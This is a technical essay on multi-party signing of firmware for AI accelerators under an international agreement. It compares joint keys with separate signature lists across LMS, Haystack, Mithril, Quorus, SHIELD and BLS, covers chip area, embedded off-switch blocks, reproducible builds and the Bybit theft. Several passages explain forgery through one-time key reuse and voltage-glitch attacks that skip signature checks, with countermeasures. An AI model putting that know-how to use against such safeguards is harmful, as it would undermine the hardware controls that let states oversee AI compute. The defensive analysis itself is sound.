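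The protection fails if the signer uses the same chains for a second message. Suppose it now signs the digit 4, with the check digit 11. A forger then has the first chain from the fourth hash onward and the second chain from the sixth onward, so it can sign any digit from 4 to 9, including 5, 6, 7 and 8, which the signer never signed.

NSA's preferred version of LMS splits a 192-bit message hash into 48 four-bit digits and adds three check digits. If a one-time key is reused once, a forger needs a hash for which it can derive every digit's signature value from the two existing signatures. LMS mixes a random value into the hash, so the forger can use an ordinary computer to try different values until the hash of its own ruleset fits.

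Each set of chains can therefore be used for only one signature. LMS and XMSS collect many one-time keys as the leaves of a tree. The signer hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. The root goes into the public key. Each signature includes the neighboring hash at every level, so a chip can recalculate the root from the leaf. A tree with 1,024 leaves has ten levels and enough keys to sign quarterly updates for 256 years, provided the signer keeps track of which leaves it has used.

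### Two groups, one leaf

Keeping track of used leaves is harder when several groups can sign. Suppose that, under a 3-of-5 rule, states A, B and C use leaf 12 for one update, and C, D and E use it for another. Only C is in both groups, so A and B don't know what D and E have signed. If C stays silent, it will have two signatures from the same leaf and can forge a third alone.

C might also cause this by accident, for example by restoring its device from an old backup. Two groups under a k-of-n rule share at least 2k − n members, which is one under 3-of-5 and three under 5-of-7. Under 5-of-7, three dishonest states could therefore obtain a forgery that should take five. With a lower threshold, such as 2-of-4, two groups may share no members and could reuse a leaf even if everyone were honest.

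A shared counter would require the holders to agree on its value before every signature. Kelsey, Lang and Lucks (2025) avoid this by giving each possible signing group its own leaves. In the example, A, B and C would have one block of leaves and C, D and E another. A leaf can then be reused only if every member of one group cooperates or fails, and k dishonest states could sign whatever they liked anyway.

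### Sharing a hash-based key

FROST works because shares of a key add up to the key, and shares of a signature add up to the signature. Hashing destroys this relationship, so Kelsey and colleagues have a dealer calculate every value on every chain in advance and hide each one so that only a complete group can reveal it.

Suppose one of these values is 1001 in binary and belongs to the group A, B and C. Each state's device uses its own secret key to generate a mask for this value, say 0101, 1110 and 0011. The dealer, which knows the keys, combines the value with all three masks by XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result, 0001, goes into a shared file. To sign, each state releases its mask, and anyone can then combine the three masks with 0001 to recover 1001. Someone with only two of the masks learns nothing about the value.

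*Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) develops this into a proposal for NIST's review of threshold schemes. Signing takes two round trips:

1. An aggregator, the equivalent of FROST's coordinator, sends the file to the chosen group.
2. Each holder returns its part of a random value that the dealer prepared for this leaf, along with its part of a check value.
3. The aggregator combines the parts and sends the results back, and each holder verifies them.
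4. Each holder releases its masks for the values that this file's hash selects.

The output is a standard LMS or XMSS signature, so the chip needs no new code. A holder's device can be as simple as a smartcard, since it stores only one secret key and a record of used leaves. The aggregator needs the shared file but no secrets. With 51 chains of 16 values and 24 bytes per value, each leaf takes about 20 kilobytes, so the file is about 20 megabytes for 1,024 leaves and 640 megabytes for 32,768. Kelsey and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 10 gibibytes for typical settings.

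The file grows with the number of leaves, and the number of signing groups determines how many leaves the states need.

| Rule | Signing groups | Groups each holder belongs to | Leaves per group, tree of 1,024 | Leaves per group, tree of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 6 | 102 | 3,276 |
| 5-of-7 | 21 | 15 | 48 | 1,560 |
| 4-of-7 | 35 | 20 | 29 | 936 |

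Under the 5-of-7 rule, 48 leaves would last 12 years if the same five states signed every quarterly update. The larger tree would remove any practical limit. A 10-of-20 rule has 184,756 possible groups, so even a tree with about a million leaves would give each group only five.

The dealer can also choose the groups freely. For an agreement that requires two large blocs and any two of four smaller states, the dealer would assign leaves to six groups. It could give an emergency group only three leaves, which would limit that group to three signatures for the life of the key. FROST has no equivalent limit.

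Haystack's main weakness for rival states is that it needs a trusted dealer, which they can't replace with a DKG like FROST's. They would have to jointly compute more than 780,000 chain hashes for a tree of 1,024 leaves while keeping every input hidden. Two rivals could instead each deal a key, with the chip requiring a signature from both. But a chip that can check two signatures can probably check five, so the states may not need a threshold scheme at all.

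NIST's rules also make key sharing difficult. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures* explains that the standard for LMS and XMSS, SP 800-208, requires key generation and signing to take place in hardware modules that don't export secret key material. The rule protects against leaf reuse, since a copied key could use the same leaves as the original. But a dealer that sends out shares appears to break the rule, because the shares are secret key material.

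The same rule prevents owners from backing up a key by cloning it to a second module, according to Thales TCT's *Quantum-Resistant Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*. Moody (2024) wrote in *Update on SP 800-208* that companies had objected to the restriction and that NIST had held public discussions about possible changes. Haystack would solve part of the underlying problem, because several devices would have to fail together before a leaf was used twice.

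### Why ML-DSA is hard to share

ML-DSA, the other signature algorithm in CNSA 2.0, needs no record of used keys. Its public key is a set of linear equations with small errors added, and its private key consists of small numbers that approximately solve them. Without the errors, anyone could find the private key with school algebra.

Signing resembles a Schnorr signature, in that the signer computes

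z = nonce + challenge × private key.

However, the nonce must be small too, so z can reveal something about the key. Suppose the private key is a single number between −2 and 2, the challenge is 1 or −1, and the nonce is a random number between −10 and 10. If the key is 2 and the challenge is 1, z can be as high as 12. No other key could produce 12 with that challenge, so anyone who saw that z would know the key.

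The signer therefore discards every z outside the range −8 to 8 and starts again with a new nonce. Each of the 17 values in this range is equally likely whatever the key, because for any key, exactly one nonce produces each value. On average, the signer succeeds in 17 of 21 attempts. In ML-DSA-87, the version that NSA requires, z consists of 1,792 numbers that must all be in range, and a signer needs about four attempts on average.

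Splitting the key among a group of signers creates two problems. First, Shamir shares can be large even when the secret is small. The shares of a secret of 2 can be any numbers up to about 8.4 million, the modulus that ML-DSA uses, so a small nonce can't hide them. Second, the holders don't know whether z is in range until they add up their contributions to it. If the total is 12, which is out of range, every holder has learned the key by the time they reject it.

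A subtler risk comes from the values that signers reveal before an attempt fails. A single signer never reveals the public value of a rejected nonce, but threshold signers often have to reveal it to one another before they can compute the challenge. The usual security proof for ML-DSA doesn't cover this disclosure.

### Mithril, Quorus and TALUS

Mithril solves both problems by using small shares and letting each holder reject its own contribution. To share the key 2 among A, B and C under a 2-of-3 rule, the group splits it into three small pieces that add up to 2, such as 1, −1 and 2. A and B both get the first piece, A and C the second, and B and C the third. Each holder is missing one piece, but any two together have all three. If A and B sign, A uses 1 − 1 = 0 and B uses 2.

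A and B each add their own nonce and release the result only if it is in range. If A's result is in range and B's isn't, the attempt fails and B withholds its result. A's released result is harmless because it was equally likely for every possible key.

All the signers have to succeed in the same attempt. With the toy probability of 17/21, five signers would do so only 35 percent of the time, but running five attempts in parallel would raise the chance of at least one success to 88 percent. The total must also be small enough for an ordinary ML-DSA verifier, so each signer's range shrinks as the group grows, while the number of pieces grows quickly. Mithril therefore suits small groups.

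Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) report that Mithril works for any threshold with up to at least six holders. Each holder sends less than one megabyte, and signing takes less than a second, even between machines around the world. The scheme stays secure even if most holders are dishonest, so it can give every state a veto. The holders can create the key together, or split an existing ML-DSA key without changing its public key. Splitting a key would suit chips that already contain a manufacturer's ML-DSA public key, but the manufacturer could keep a copy of the private key.

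Quorus, by Alexander Bienstock and four colleagues, uses Shamir's sharing and general multiparty computation, which calculates with numbers while they stay divided among the holders. This lets the holders check whether z is in range before anyone sees it. Quorus scales to any number of holders and needs as little as 100 kilobytes per holder for each attempt. However, it requires an honest majority. Three dishonest states in a group of five could defeat it, so it can't enforce a 5-of-5 rule.

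TALUS joined NIST's list of proposed threshold schemes in July 2026. Its two-person team proposes methods for signing and key generation, as do the Mithril and Quorus teams. The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply.

SHIELD, the scheme in Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues' *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust*, protects most strictly against leaks. It runs every step of the official ML-DSA algorithm on numbers split among the key holders, none of whom sees any part of a rejected signature. The paper argues that earlier schemes, including those behind Mithril and Quorus, depart from the official signing procedure and would need a new security review before US agencies could use them. A chip can check signatures from all these schemes in the ordinary way, so the objection concerns only the signing process.

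| | Mithril | Quorus | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | At least six | Any number | Any number, but all must sign |
| Dishonest holders it withstands | k − 1 | Fewer than half | All but one |
| Who creates the key | The holders together, or the owner of an existing key | The holders together | A trusted dealer |
| Reported cost | Under 1 megabyte per holder, under 1 second worldwide | From 100 kilobytes per holder and attempt | Under half a second with four servers |

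The number of rounds matters more than these times if each state keeps its device in a vault. Espitau, one of Mithril's designers, estimates that schemes designed for threshold signing take two to four rounds and general multiparty computation takes about 15. A third approach, which computes on encrypted data, takes two rounds but is much slower.

Mithril is the best fit of these schemes for five states that want a 5-of-5 or 3-of-5 key, because it needs neither a dealer nor an honest majority. However, it is new, and researchers have found fatal gaps in the proofs and code of threshold ECDSA protocols that had looked sound for years.

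Its users would also have to protect key generation against future quantum computers. If the states sent one another secret pieces of the key in 2027 over channels that relied on elliptic curves, a spy could record the traffic, decrypt it in 2035 and rebuild the key, even if the signature algorithm itself was quantum-resistant.

### Schemes designed for sharing

Other lattice schemes avoid rejection by using much larger nonces. If the toy nonce ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, z would fall into a range that leaked information in only about 0.2 percent of signatures, so the signer could skip the check. Real schemes use noise with a smoother distribution and, because small leaks add up, limit the number of signatures per key. The larger nonces usually make signatures larger too. Niot and del Pino kept rejection in *Finally! A Compact Lattice-Based Threshold Signature* and, for small thresholds,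 got signatures nearly as small as a single signer's.

PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* describes two of the newer designs, Hermine as non-interactive and Tanuki as a two-round scheme. A non-interactive scheme would be convenient for states with offline devices, since each state could sign in a single trip, as it could with a list of separate signatures.

An ordinary ML-DSA verifier rejects signatures from either scheme, so the states would have to put a new verification algorithm into the root of trust, where they couldn't correct it later. NIST has not standardized either scheme. NSA tells owners of national security systems not to use algorithms outside its list, and says it has no generally approved solution for threshold signatures of any kind.

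Another approach is to collect separate hash-based signatures and compress them. In *Towards threshold hash-based signatures for post-quantum distributed validators* (2025), an aggregator checks k signatures and produces one proof that it checked them. *Threshold Signatures in the Head* (2026) describes a more general design that adds as little as 200 bytes per signer. Both designs would also need new verification code on the chip, and with only five states signing, there would be little to compress.

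### How firm the assumptions are

All the ML-DSA schemes would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying lattice problems. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, and other researchers found an error in it about a week later. Even if it had been correct, the algorithm would not have broken ML-DSA at its actual settings, but for several days experts couldn't rule out a major advance.

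US agencies have not changed course since. In March 2026, Stern said NSA expected no major revisions to its list during the transition, and in its October report NIST still tells organizations to move to the same standards. People or AI systems could still make a mathematical discovery that undermines those standards.

Hash-based signatures carry less of this risk. Secure boot already relies on SHA-256, whatever signature algorithm the chip uses, because someone who could construct two files with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and then swap in the other. LMS adds almost no new assumption, while ML-DSA adds the difficulty of lattice problems. This is a good reason to choose LMS or XMSS for a checking algorithm that has to last for a chip's whole life. Unfortunately, they are also the schemes whose signing keys states can't share without a dealer.

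### A separate signature from each state

If each state signs with its own quantum-resistant key, most of these difficulties disappear. Nobody has to deal a key, hide rejected attempts or divide leaves among groups. Each state keeps track of its own leaves, and if it uses one twice, a forger can fake only that state's vote. Standard products can already make and check LMS signatures.

The drawback is that the signatures are larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes about 4.6 kilobytes (Regenscheid, 2026), compared with 64 bytes for an ECDSA signature on the common P-256 curve. Five ML-DSA-87 signatures take about 23 kilobytes, which is small beside a firmware file of several megabytes, but storing the keys and checking the signatures also demands more of the chip.

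A state that uses LMS has to plan for a broken module, because it can't back up the key. Each state could register two LMS keys, held in modules at different sites, and the chip would accept a signature from either key but count the state only once. A state that prefers ML-DSA can back up its key, because ML-DSA has no leaves to track.

Each state on a list can still use a different algorithm, which may matter because China began a program in 2025 to select its own post-quantum algorithms. But even with a mix of algorithms, if three of five states used ML-DSA under a 3-of-5 rule, a break in lattice cryptography would let an attacker forge all three required votes. The states could prevent this by each signing with both LMS and ML-DSA and programming the chip to count a vote only if both signatures are valid.

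## What the chip must verify, and what that costs in silicon

With a 5-of-7 list, a chip has to check five signatures, where a joint key would need one. Checking takes time at every boot and requires circuits or memory for code. The chip also needs permanent storage for the public keys, or for something that identifies them. Nobody can repair the root of trust's checking logic after manufacture, so the states have to audit all of it in advance.

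A joint key reduces the first and third of these costs, but the savings depend on the algorithm. BLS also avoids the signing rounds that make FROST awkward for states with offline devices.

### BLS, where each holder signs alone

BLS is named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, and the League of Entropy uses a threshold version of it. A BLS signer hashes the message to a group element and raises that element to the power of the private key, without using a nonce. For example, if a message hashes to 16, the signature with the toy key 7 is 16^7 mod 23, which is 18.

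Holders 1 and 3 can each do this with their own shares, 10 and 5. Holder 1 gets 16^10 → 13 and holder 3 gets 16^5 → 6. Anyone can then raise each result to that holder's weight and multiply:

13^7 × 6^5 → 9 × 2 = 18.

The chip knows the starting value 2, the public key 13, the hash 16 and the signature 18. It has to confirm that the same secret power leads from 2 to 13 and from 16 to 18. In a realistic group it can't find that power, but it can compare the two steps with a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements and moves their powers outside:

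e(X^a, Y^b) = e(X, Y)^(ab).

The chip tests whether e(18, 2) = e(16, 13). Since 18 is 16^7 and 13 is 2^7, both sides equal e(16, 2)^7. Real pairings take their two inputs from different groups, but the test is the same.

Each state could therefore sign in one trip to the vault, without storing nonces between rounds. Nobody has to choose the signers in advance, and if one state doesn't respond, the others' contributions are still usable. A coordinator can check each contribution with the same equation, using the public value of that holder's share. A list of separate signatures has these advantages too, but with BLS the chip stores only one key.

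The drawback is the pairing. *A Low-Power BLS12-381 Pairing Crypto-Processor for Internet-of-Things Security Applications* (Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2022) describes the first chip built for BLS12-381, a widely used pairing curve. The circuit has 112,000 logic gates and 16 kilobytes of memory, and occupies 0.2 square millimeters in an older 40-nanometer process. One pairing takes about 3.4 million clock cycles. A signature check needs two pairings, although they can share their final stage. The chip must also hash the message onto the curve. Based on the paper's operation counts, the whole check would take about 5.4 million cycles, or 60 milliseconds at the circuit's top speed of 90 MHz.

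An ordinary elliptic-curve signature check takes far fewer cycles than a BLS check. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has a circuit that checks an ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve in 1.22 million cycles, according to its publisher, the industry group CHIPS Alliance. Five such checks take 6.1 million cycles. The comparison is rough because the two circuits differ in design, but it suggests that one BLS check takes nearly as long as checking a list of five ECDSA signatures.

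Pairings are also harder to audit, because they use arithmetic on numbers with twelve 381-bit components. Choosing a curve has been risky too. Unterluggauer and Wenger computed a pairing on a small microcontroller in under a second (*Efficient Pairings and ECC for Embedded Systems*, 2014), but Banerjee and Chandrakasan now rate the curve's security as low because of advances in cryptanalysis. A chip with that curve in its root of trust could not have switched to another. Banerjee and Chandrakasan described standardization of BLS12-381 as ongoing, and the specification for BLS signatures was still a draft in 2025. BLS is also vulnerable to quantum computers, which makes it a poor choice for a new root of trust that has to last into the late 2030s.

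### Sizes and times

STMicroelectronics' *STM32U5 Series* reports how long a 160 MHz microcontroller takes to check signatures in software. The table below lists these times beside figures for dedicated circuits. The last three columns cover a 5-of-7 list, for which the chip needs seven keys and checks five signatures.

| | Key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | One check in software | One check in a dedicated circuit | Seven keys (bytes) | Five signatures (bytes) | Five checks in software |
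|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 25 ms | – | 224 | 320 | 125 ms |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | 90 ms | 1,220,000 cycles | 672 | 480 | 450 ms |
| BLS12-381 | 96 | 48 | – | about 5,400,000 cycles | – | – | – |
| LMS | 48 | 1,620 | about 11 ms | about 30,000 cycles | 336 | 8,100 | about 55 ms |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 38 ms | 18,800 cycles | 18,144 | 23,135 | 191 ms |

The LMS times are estimates. Checking one signature with Caliptra's settings requires hashing about 440 blocks of data on average, and each estimate is that number multiplied by the measured time to hash one block with SHA-256. The estimates exclude the time to move data in and out of the circuit.

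Quantum-resistant signatures are larger but not always slower to check. In software, ML-DSA-87 takes about one and a half times as long to check as Ed25519 but less than half as long as P-384. Caliptra's dedicated circuit checks it 65 times faster than P-384, but the circuit is large, at 0.114 square millimeters in a 5-nanometer process according to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*. Most of that area protects secret keys from attackers who measure the chip's power use while it signs. Checking a signature involves no secrets, so it doesn't need this protection, and without it the circuit takes up 0.037 square millimeters. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports similar speeds, but its figures come from synthesizing the design with chip-design software, whereas Banerjee and Chandrakasan measured a finished chip.

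Designers can also trade speed for area. The nonprofit lowRISC helps develop OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. Its article *A Side-Channel-Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes software that checks a signature in about 300,000 cycles on a shared arithmetic unit. This takes 16 times as many cycles as the dedicated circuit, but still less than a millisecond at 400 MHz.

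### One root of trust, one occasional update

For a single root of trust, these overheads are only a slight reason to prefer a joint key. Caliptra takes 15.3 milliseconds to check five P-384 signatures at 400 MHz, compared with 3.1 milliseconds for one. If 100,000 chips restarted every day, the four extra checks would take about 20 minutes of chip time a day across all of them, out of 2.4 million chip-hours.

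Hashing the firmware can take much longer than checking signatures, but the chip does it only once, however many states sign. On the STMicroelectronics microcontroller, hashing a four-megabyte file takes about 1.1 seconds, nine times as long as checking five Ed25519 signatures. Caliptra's signatures cover only a short header, so extra signatures don't require the chip to read the firmware again. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which lists a hash for each piece of firmware.

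The chip can reuse one checking circuit for all five signatures, so checking a list of them takes almost no extra area. Even Caliptra's full ML-DSA circuit would take up 0.014 percent of an H100's die, which is about 814 square millimeters.

The chip needs little permanent storage for the keys because its fuses can hold a 384-bit hash of the whole list. Caliptra already identifies its manufacturer's keys this way. Storing seven ML-DSA-87 keys in full would take 145,152 fuse bits.

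Auditors must also review the code that checks signatures. On the microcontroller, this code and its constants take up about 19 kilobytes for Ed25519 and 16 for P-384. A loop that counts valid signatures would add far less, but it would have to handle duplicate signers, malformed lists and missing entries correctly. A joint key avoids this loop, but if it needed an algorithm that the chip lacked, auditors would have more new code to read than if the chip counted signatures in a format it already supported.

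### What current roots of trust accept

Caliptra already requires approval from two parties. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, which specifies the boot code for version 2.1, requires the chip's manufacturer and its owner to each sign the firmware with ECDSA P-384 and with either LMS or ML-DSA-87. The boot code therefore checks four signatures. Version 2.0 added support for ML-DSA-87 in April 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

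Two states could get a 2-of-2 rule without changing the boot code if one took the manufacturer's role and the other took the owner's. Caliptra has no third role. Its fuses can identify up to four ECDSA keys for the manufacturer, along with either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys, but each update names one active key of each type, and the chip checks only those. If four states each received one ECDSA key and one ML-DSA key, any one of them could sign alone in the manufacturer's role.

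Other chips, such as Espressif's inexpensive microcontrollers, have the same limitation. Their firmware can carry several signature blocks, but Espressif's *Secure Boot V2* states that a valid signature in any one of them is enough. A manufacturer's claim that a chip supports several keys may therefore describe a 1-of-n rule, whereas a treaty needs a rule that requires several parties to sign.

A shared key would also be harder to use on Caliptra than one would expect from the compatibility argument. The boot code verifies ECDSA signatures, which FROST can't produce. The states would need two threshold schemes in parallel, one for ECDSA and one for LMS or ML-DSA. The LMS or ML-DSA scheme would require either Haystack's trusted dealer or a new protocol such as Mithril. Requiring both signatures would add protection, because someone who extracted the joint ECDSA key through one of the flaws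 common in threshold ECDSA would still need the second key.

A list would need new code but no new circuits. Caliptra's boot code has commands that other parts of the chip can call to check a single P-384 or ML-DSA signature. A guarantee processor built around Caliptra could call one of these commands five times and count the valid signatures.

OpenTitan's first chip design, Earl Grey, also combines two types of signature. Its boot code uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve alongside SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that doesn't require signers to track used keys (OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*). The chip holds its authorized keys in write-once memory. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* divides them into test, development and production keys, which work at different stages of a chip's life. Each boot stage has its own signer, and the chip's owner signs the bootloader and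 operating system.

Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a chip can change owners only if its creator or current owner endorses the new owner's keys. This procedure doesn't require several owners to approve the same update. An owner could install a bootloader that counts signatures from several states, but could later replace it without their approval.

Nvidia helped develop Caliptra with AMD, Google, Microsoft and others, and Saarinen's *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* notes that version 1.0 is already in commercial data-center chips. Nvidia's involvement doesn't mean that its AI accelerators accept the same signatures as Caliptra. States that wanted to put a joint key into them would first have to confirm with Nvidia which algorithms the boot code checks and how many approvals it can require.

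### Thousands of checks on one chip

The silicon needed for verification might matter more if a chip contained thousands of separate checkers. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and disables that function unless the block has recently received authorization.

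1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authorizer.
2. The authorizer signs a license for that number.
3. The block checks the license against a public key wired into its circuit and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To use a chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

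Petrie bases the estimate of each block's size on a smart-card processor that performs ECDSA with fewer than 9,000 gates. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. This estimate is theoretical, since nobody has fitted the blocks into an accelerator.

A 5-of-7 list would increase that area only slightly, because each block could check the five signatures one after another on the same ECDSA circuit. Storing seven 512-bit keys instead of one would add about 3,000 transistors per block, if each wired-in bit takes one transistor. The total would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54 percent of the chip, plus a little logic for counting signatures. Each check would take five times as long, which seems acceptable if licenses arrive twice a day. Five circuits working in parallel would avoid the delay but take up about 2.5 percent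 of the chip.

Producing the licenses is the larger problem. Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licenses a day. The authorizer would have to sign two billion licenses daily, or about 23,000 per second. (Over five years this comes to 3.65 trillion, a tenth of the total Petrie gives.) With FROST, the states would have to complete 23,000 two-round sessions per second, with their key shares on networked machines instead of in vaults. With a list of separate signatures, each of five states would sign just as many licenses, but without waiting for the others. Each chip would receive 640 kilobytes a day instead of 128, which would still be easy to deliver.

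The states could avoid most of this work by signing requests in batches. The random numbers from a billion blocks would become the leaves of a hash tree like the one in LMS, and each state would sign only the root. Each block would receive the signatures and 30 neighboring hashes, which total less than a kilobyte, to prove that its number was in the tree. Each state would then sign twice a day under either design. Each block would also need a hash circuit. The SHA-256 circuit on Banerjee and Chandrakasan's chip has 23,000 gates, and adding one to each of 10,000 blocks would raise the blocks' share of the chip to about 1.6 percent.

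BLS would remove the signing rounds without batching, but its circuits are too large to copy thousands of times. Assuming four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, Banerjee and Chandrakasan's design has about 1.2 million transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 15 percent of an H100's total. ML-DSA would take up even more of the chip. Even without protection for secret keys, 10,000 copies of Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit would occupy 366 square millimeters, nearly half the H100's die. A circuit that only checked signatures could be smaller.

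Petrie wants some of the blocks to be quantum-resistant. LMS would suit them because checking an LMS signature takes little more than a hash circuit. But the largest LMS tree that Caliptra supports has 33.6 million one-time keys, which would last 24 minutes at 23,000 signatures per second. With batching, a tree of 1,024 keys would last more than 16 months.

The best argument for a joint key in this design is that the public keys are permanent. Petrie has them wired into the circuit to prevent anyone from misconfiguring them, so no update can replace them. If a state left a 5-of-7 list, its key could still provide one of the five required signatures on every existing chip. The holders of a joint key could reshare it without the departing state, but at least three of the original seven would have to erase their old shares. Otherwise, five old shares could still sign, and the states couldn't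 move those chips to a new key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage under either design.

### Making a chip skip the check

Neither a joint key nor a list protects a chip if an attacker can make it skip the signature check. After checking a signature, the processor reads the result and either starts the firmware or stops. Petrie and Aarne warn about voltage glitching attacks, in which someone with physical access briefly disturbs the power supply at that moment. An unprotected processor may then misread the result or skip the instruction that would have stopped it.

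Requiring more signatures doesn't necessarily make a glitch attack harder. A 5-of-7 check may involve five long calculations, but it can end in a single decision about whether the count has reached five. One well-timed glitch at that point could make the chip accept an update that none of the seven states signed.

A counter of valid signatures can give the attacker an extra target. In binary, 1 is 001 and 5 is 101, so a glitch that flipped a single bit could change the count from one to five. A safer program would record each state's approval as a separate long bit pattern and check all the patterns again before starting the firmware.

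Caliptra uses similar precautions. When its boot code checks an ML-DSA signature, it represents success and failure with two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit, so a few flipped bits can't turn one into the other. The ML-DSA circuit returns a 64-byte value instead of a yes or no, and the firmware must compare that value with part of the signature.

Repeating the decision at an unpredictable time also helps. Suppose a glitch works once in 1,000 attempts and an attacker can restart the chip every ten seconds. The attack then takes a little under three hours on average. If the attacker must glitch two independent decisions during the same boot, the chance of success falls to one in a million and the average time rises to 116 days.

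Petrie's security blocks take this approach much further by requiring an attacker to glitch thousands of separate circuits. One disturbance to the power supply could affect many blocks at once, so Petrie suggests running their checks at random times. Blocks could also contain detectors that reset the usage allowance when they sense a glitch.

A stolen signing key works on every chip that trusts it, whereas a glitch usually affects one chip and has to be repeated after each restart. That makes glitching less attractive to an outside thief. But a state that owns the data center has constant access to its chips and could attach a small device to each board to repeat the glitch automatically. The flexHEG enclosure would have to keep such a device away from the chip's power supply.

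## Knowing what is being signed and showing that nothing else was

A valid joint signature under a 5-of-7 rule shows that at least five key holders signed a particular file. It doesn't show that their officials knew what the file would do, or that the key holders signed nothing else, such as a more lenient ruleset for a few favored data centers.

### From source code to release

Suppose engineers have finished version 44 of the treaty firmware and published its source code. A careful signing round would have six steps.

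1. Each state's reviewers read the changes since version 43.
2. Each state compiles the code on its own machines and hashes the resulting file.
3. The states compare their hashes.
4. Officials carry the file to the vault, where the offline signing device hashes it again and displays the hash, the version number and the expiry date.
5. The devices sign, in two rounds if the states use FROST.
6. The coordinator combines the shares. Each state checks the signature and tries the update on a few chips before anyone releases it.

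The hashes match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often are not. For example, a compiler may write the time of day into the file, and a difference of one second then produces an unrelated hash. *Kettle* (2026) notes that a single non-reproducible component in the chain breaks the guarantee, and proposes attested builds instead, in which the build environment supplies evidence of what it did. Rival states would then have to trust that environment, so they have good reason to do the work of making the firmware reproducible.

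According to *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025), reproducibility helps users only if independent parties rebuild the software and compare results, and very few do. Seven states that suspect one another would have a strong motive to rebuild and compare every time.

Matching hashes show that everyone compiled the same code, but that code could still contain a backdoor that all the reviewers missed. The compiler could also insert one. If all seven states use the same tampered compiler, their files will contain the same backdoor and their hashes will still match. Using different compilers wouldn't solve this, because different compilers produce different files. As a defense, *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends bootstrappable builds, in which engineers build the compiler itself up from a program small enough to inspect.

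At the vault, an official has to compare all 64 characters of the displayed hash with the hash from the state's own build. Checking only the first eight would be unsafe, because an attacker could make small changes to a malicious file until those eight matched. That takes about 4.3 billion tries, or seconds on a graphics card.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes similar checks for cryptocurrency users, who should read the transaction on one computer, compare its hash with the one on their signing device, and decode it again on a second computer. The company considers this an impossible burden for every transaction, but it is reasonable for officials who sign four times a year.

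### A month for an update, two days for a patch

Nobody has run a round like this, so all the times below are estimates. They assume that a routine update changes 5,000 lines of code and that a reviewer reads 100 lines an hour. At that rate, reading the changes would take 50 hours, and the table allows three weeks because the engineers also have to answer questions and correct mistakes. An urgent patch might change only 50 lines, but reviewers would still need about a day to test whether it fixed one vulnerability without introducing another. Each trip to the vault takes up to three days in a routine round, or six hours if officials are on call.

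| Step | Routine update (estimate) | Urgent patch (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | 21 days | 24 hours |
| Builds and hash comparison | 2 days | 4 hours |
| Two trips to the vault | 6 days | 12 hours |
| Final tests and release | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Total | 30 days | 42 hours |

The totals exclude the time governments spend deciding whether they want the update. A build that doesn't match could add days while engineers look for the cause.

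With a list of separate signatures, each state would make one trip instead of two, which would reduce the totals to 27 days and 36 hours. The choice between the two designs therefore affects the schedule much less than the review does. States that renew their ruleset every two months would have to finish writing each version a month before they needed it.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its authorized signers approved a transaction different from the one on their screens. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Other accounts give a slightly lower figure for the loss, such as $1.46 billion in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* from Communications of the ACM.

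Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from three people with separate keys. These signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarizes the findings of Safe and the security firm Mandiant. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, took over the developer's cloud sessions, and had malicious code on the website between 19 and 21 February.

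*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the code did. The site worked normally for Safe's other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of it, sent a different transaction to the signer's device, and restored the original data once the device had signed.

The substituted transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it changed the address of the program that controlled the wallet. The wallet then began to run the thieves' program. The three signers had, in effect, authorized a malicious firmware update, which let the thieves empty the wallet without any more signatures.

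The signers' devices received the real transaction and could have revealed the switch, but some devices show only a hash, and others show fields that are hard to interpret. The clearest sign was a field that read 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had knowingly approved a similar transaction in January. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. He later said he hadn't checked the data on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

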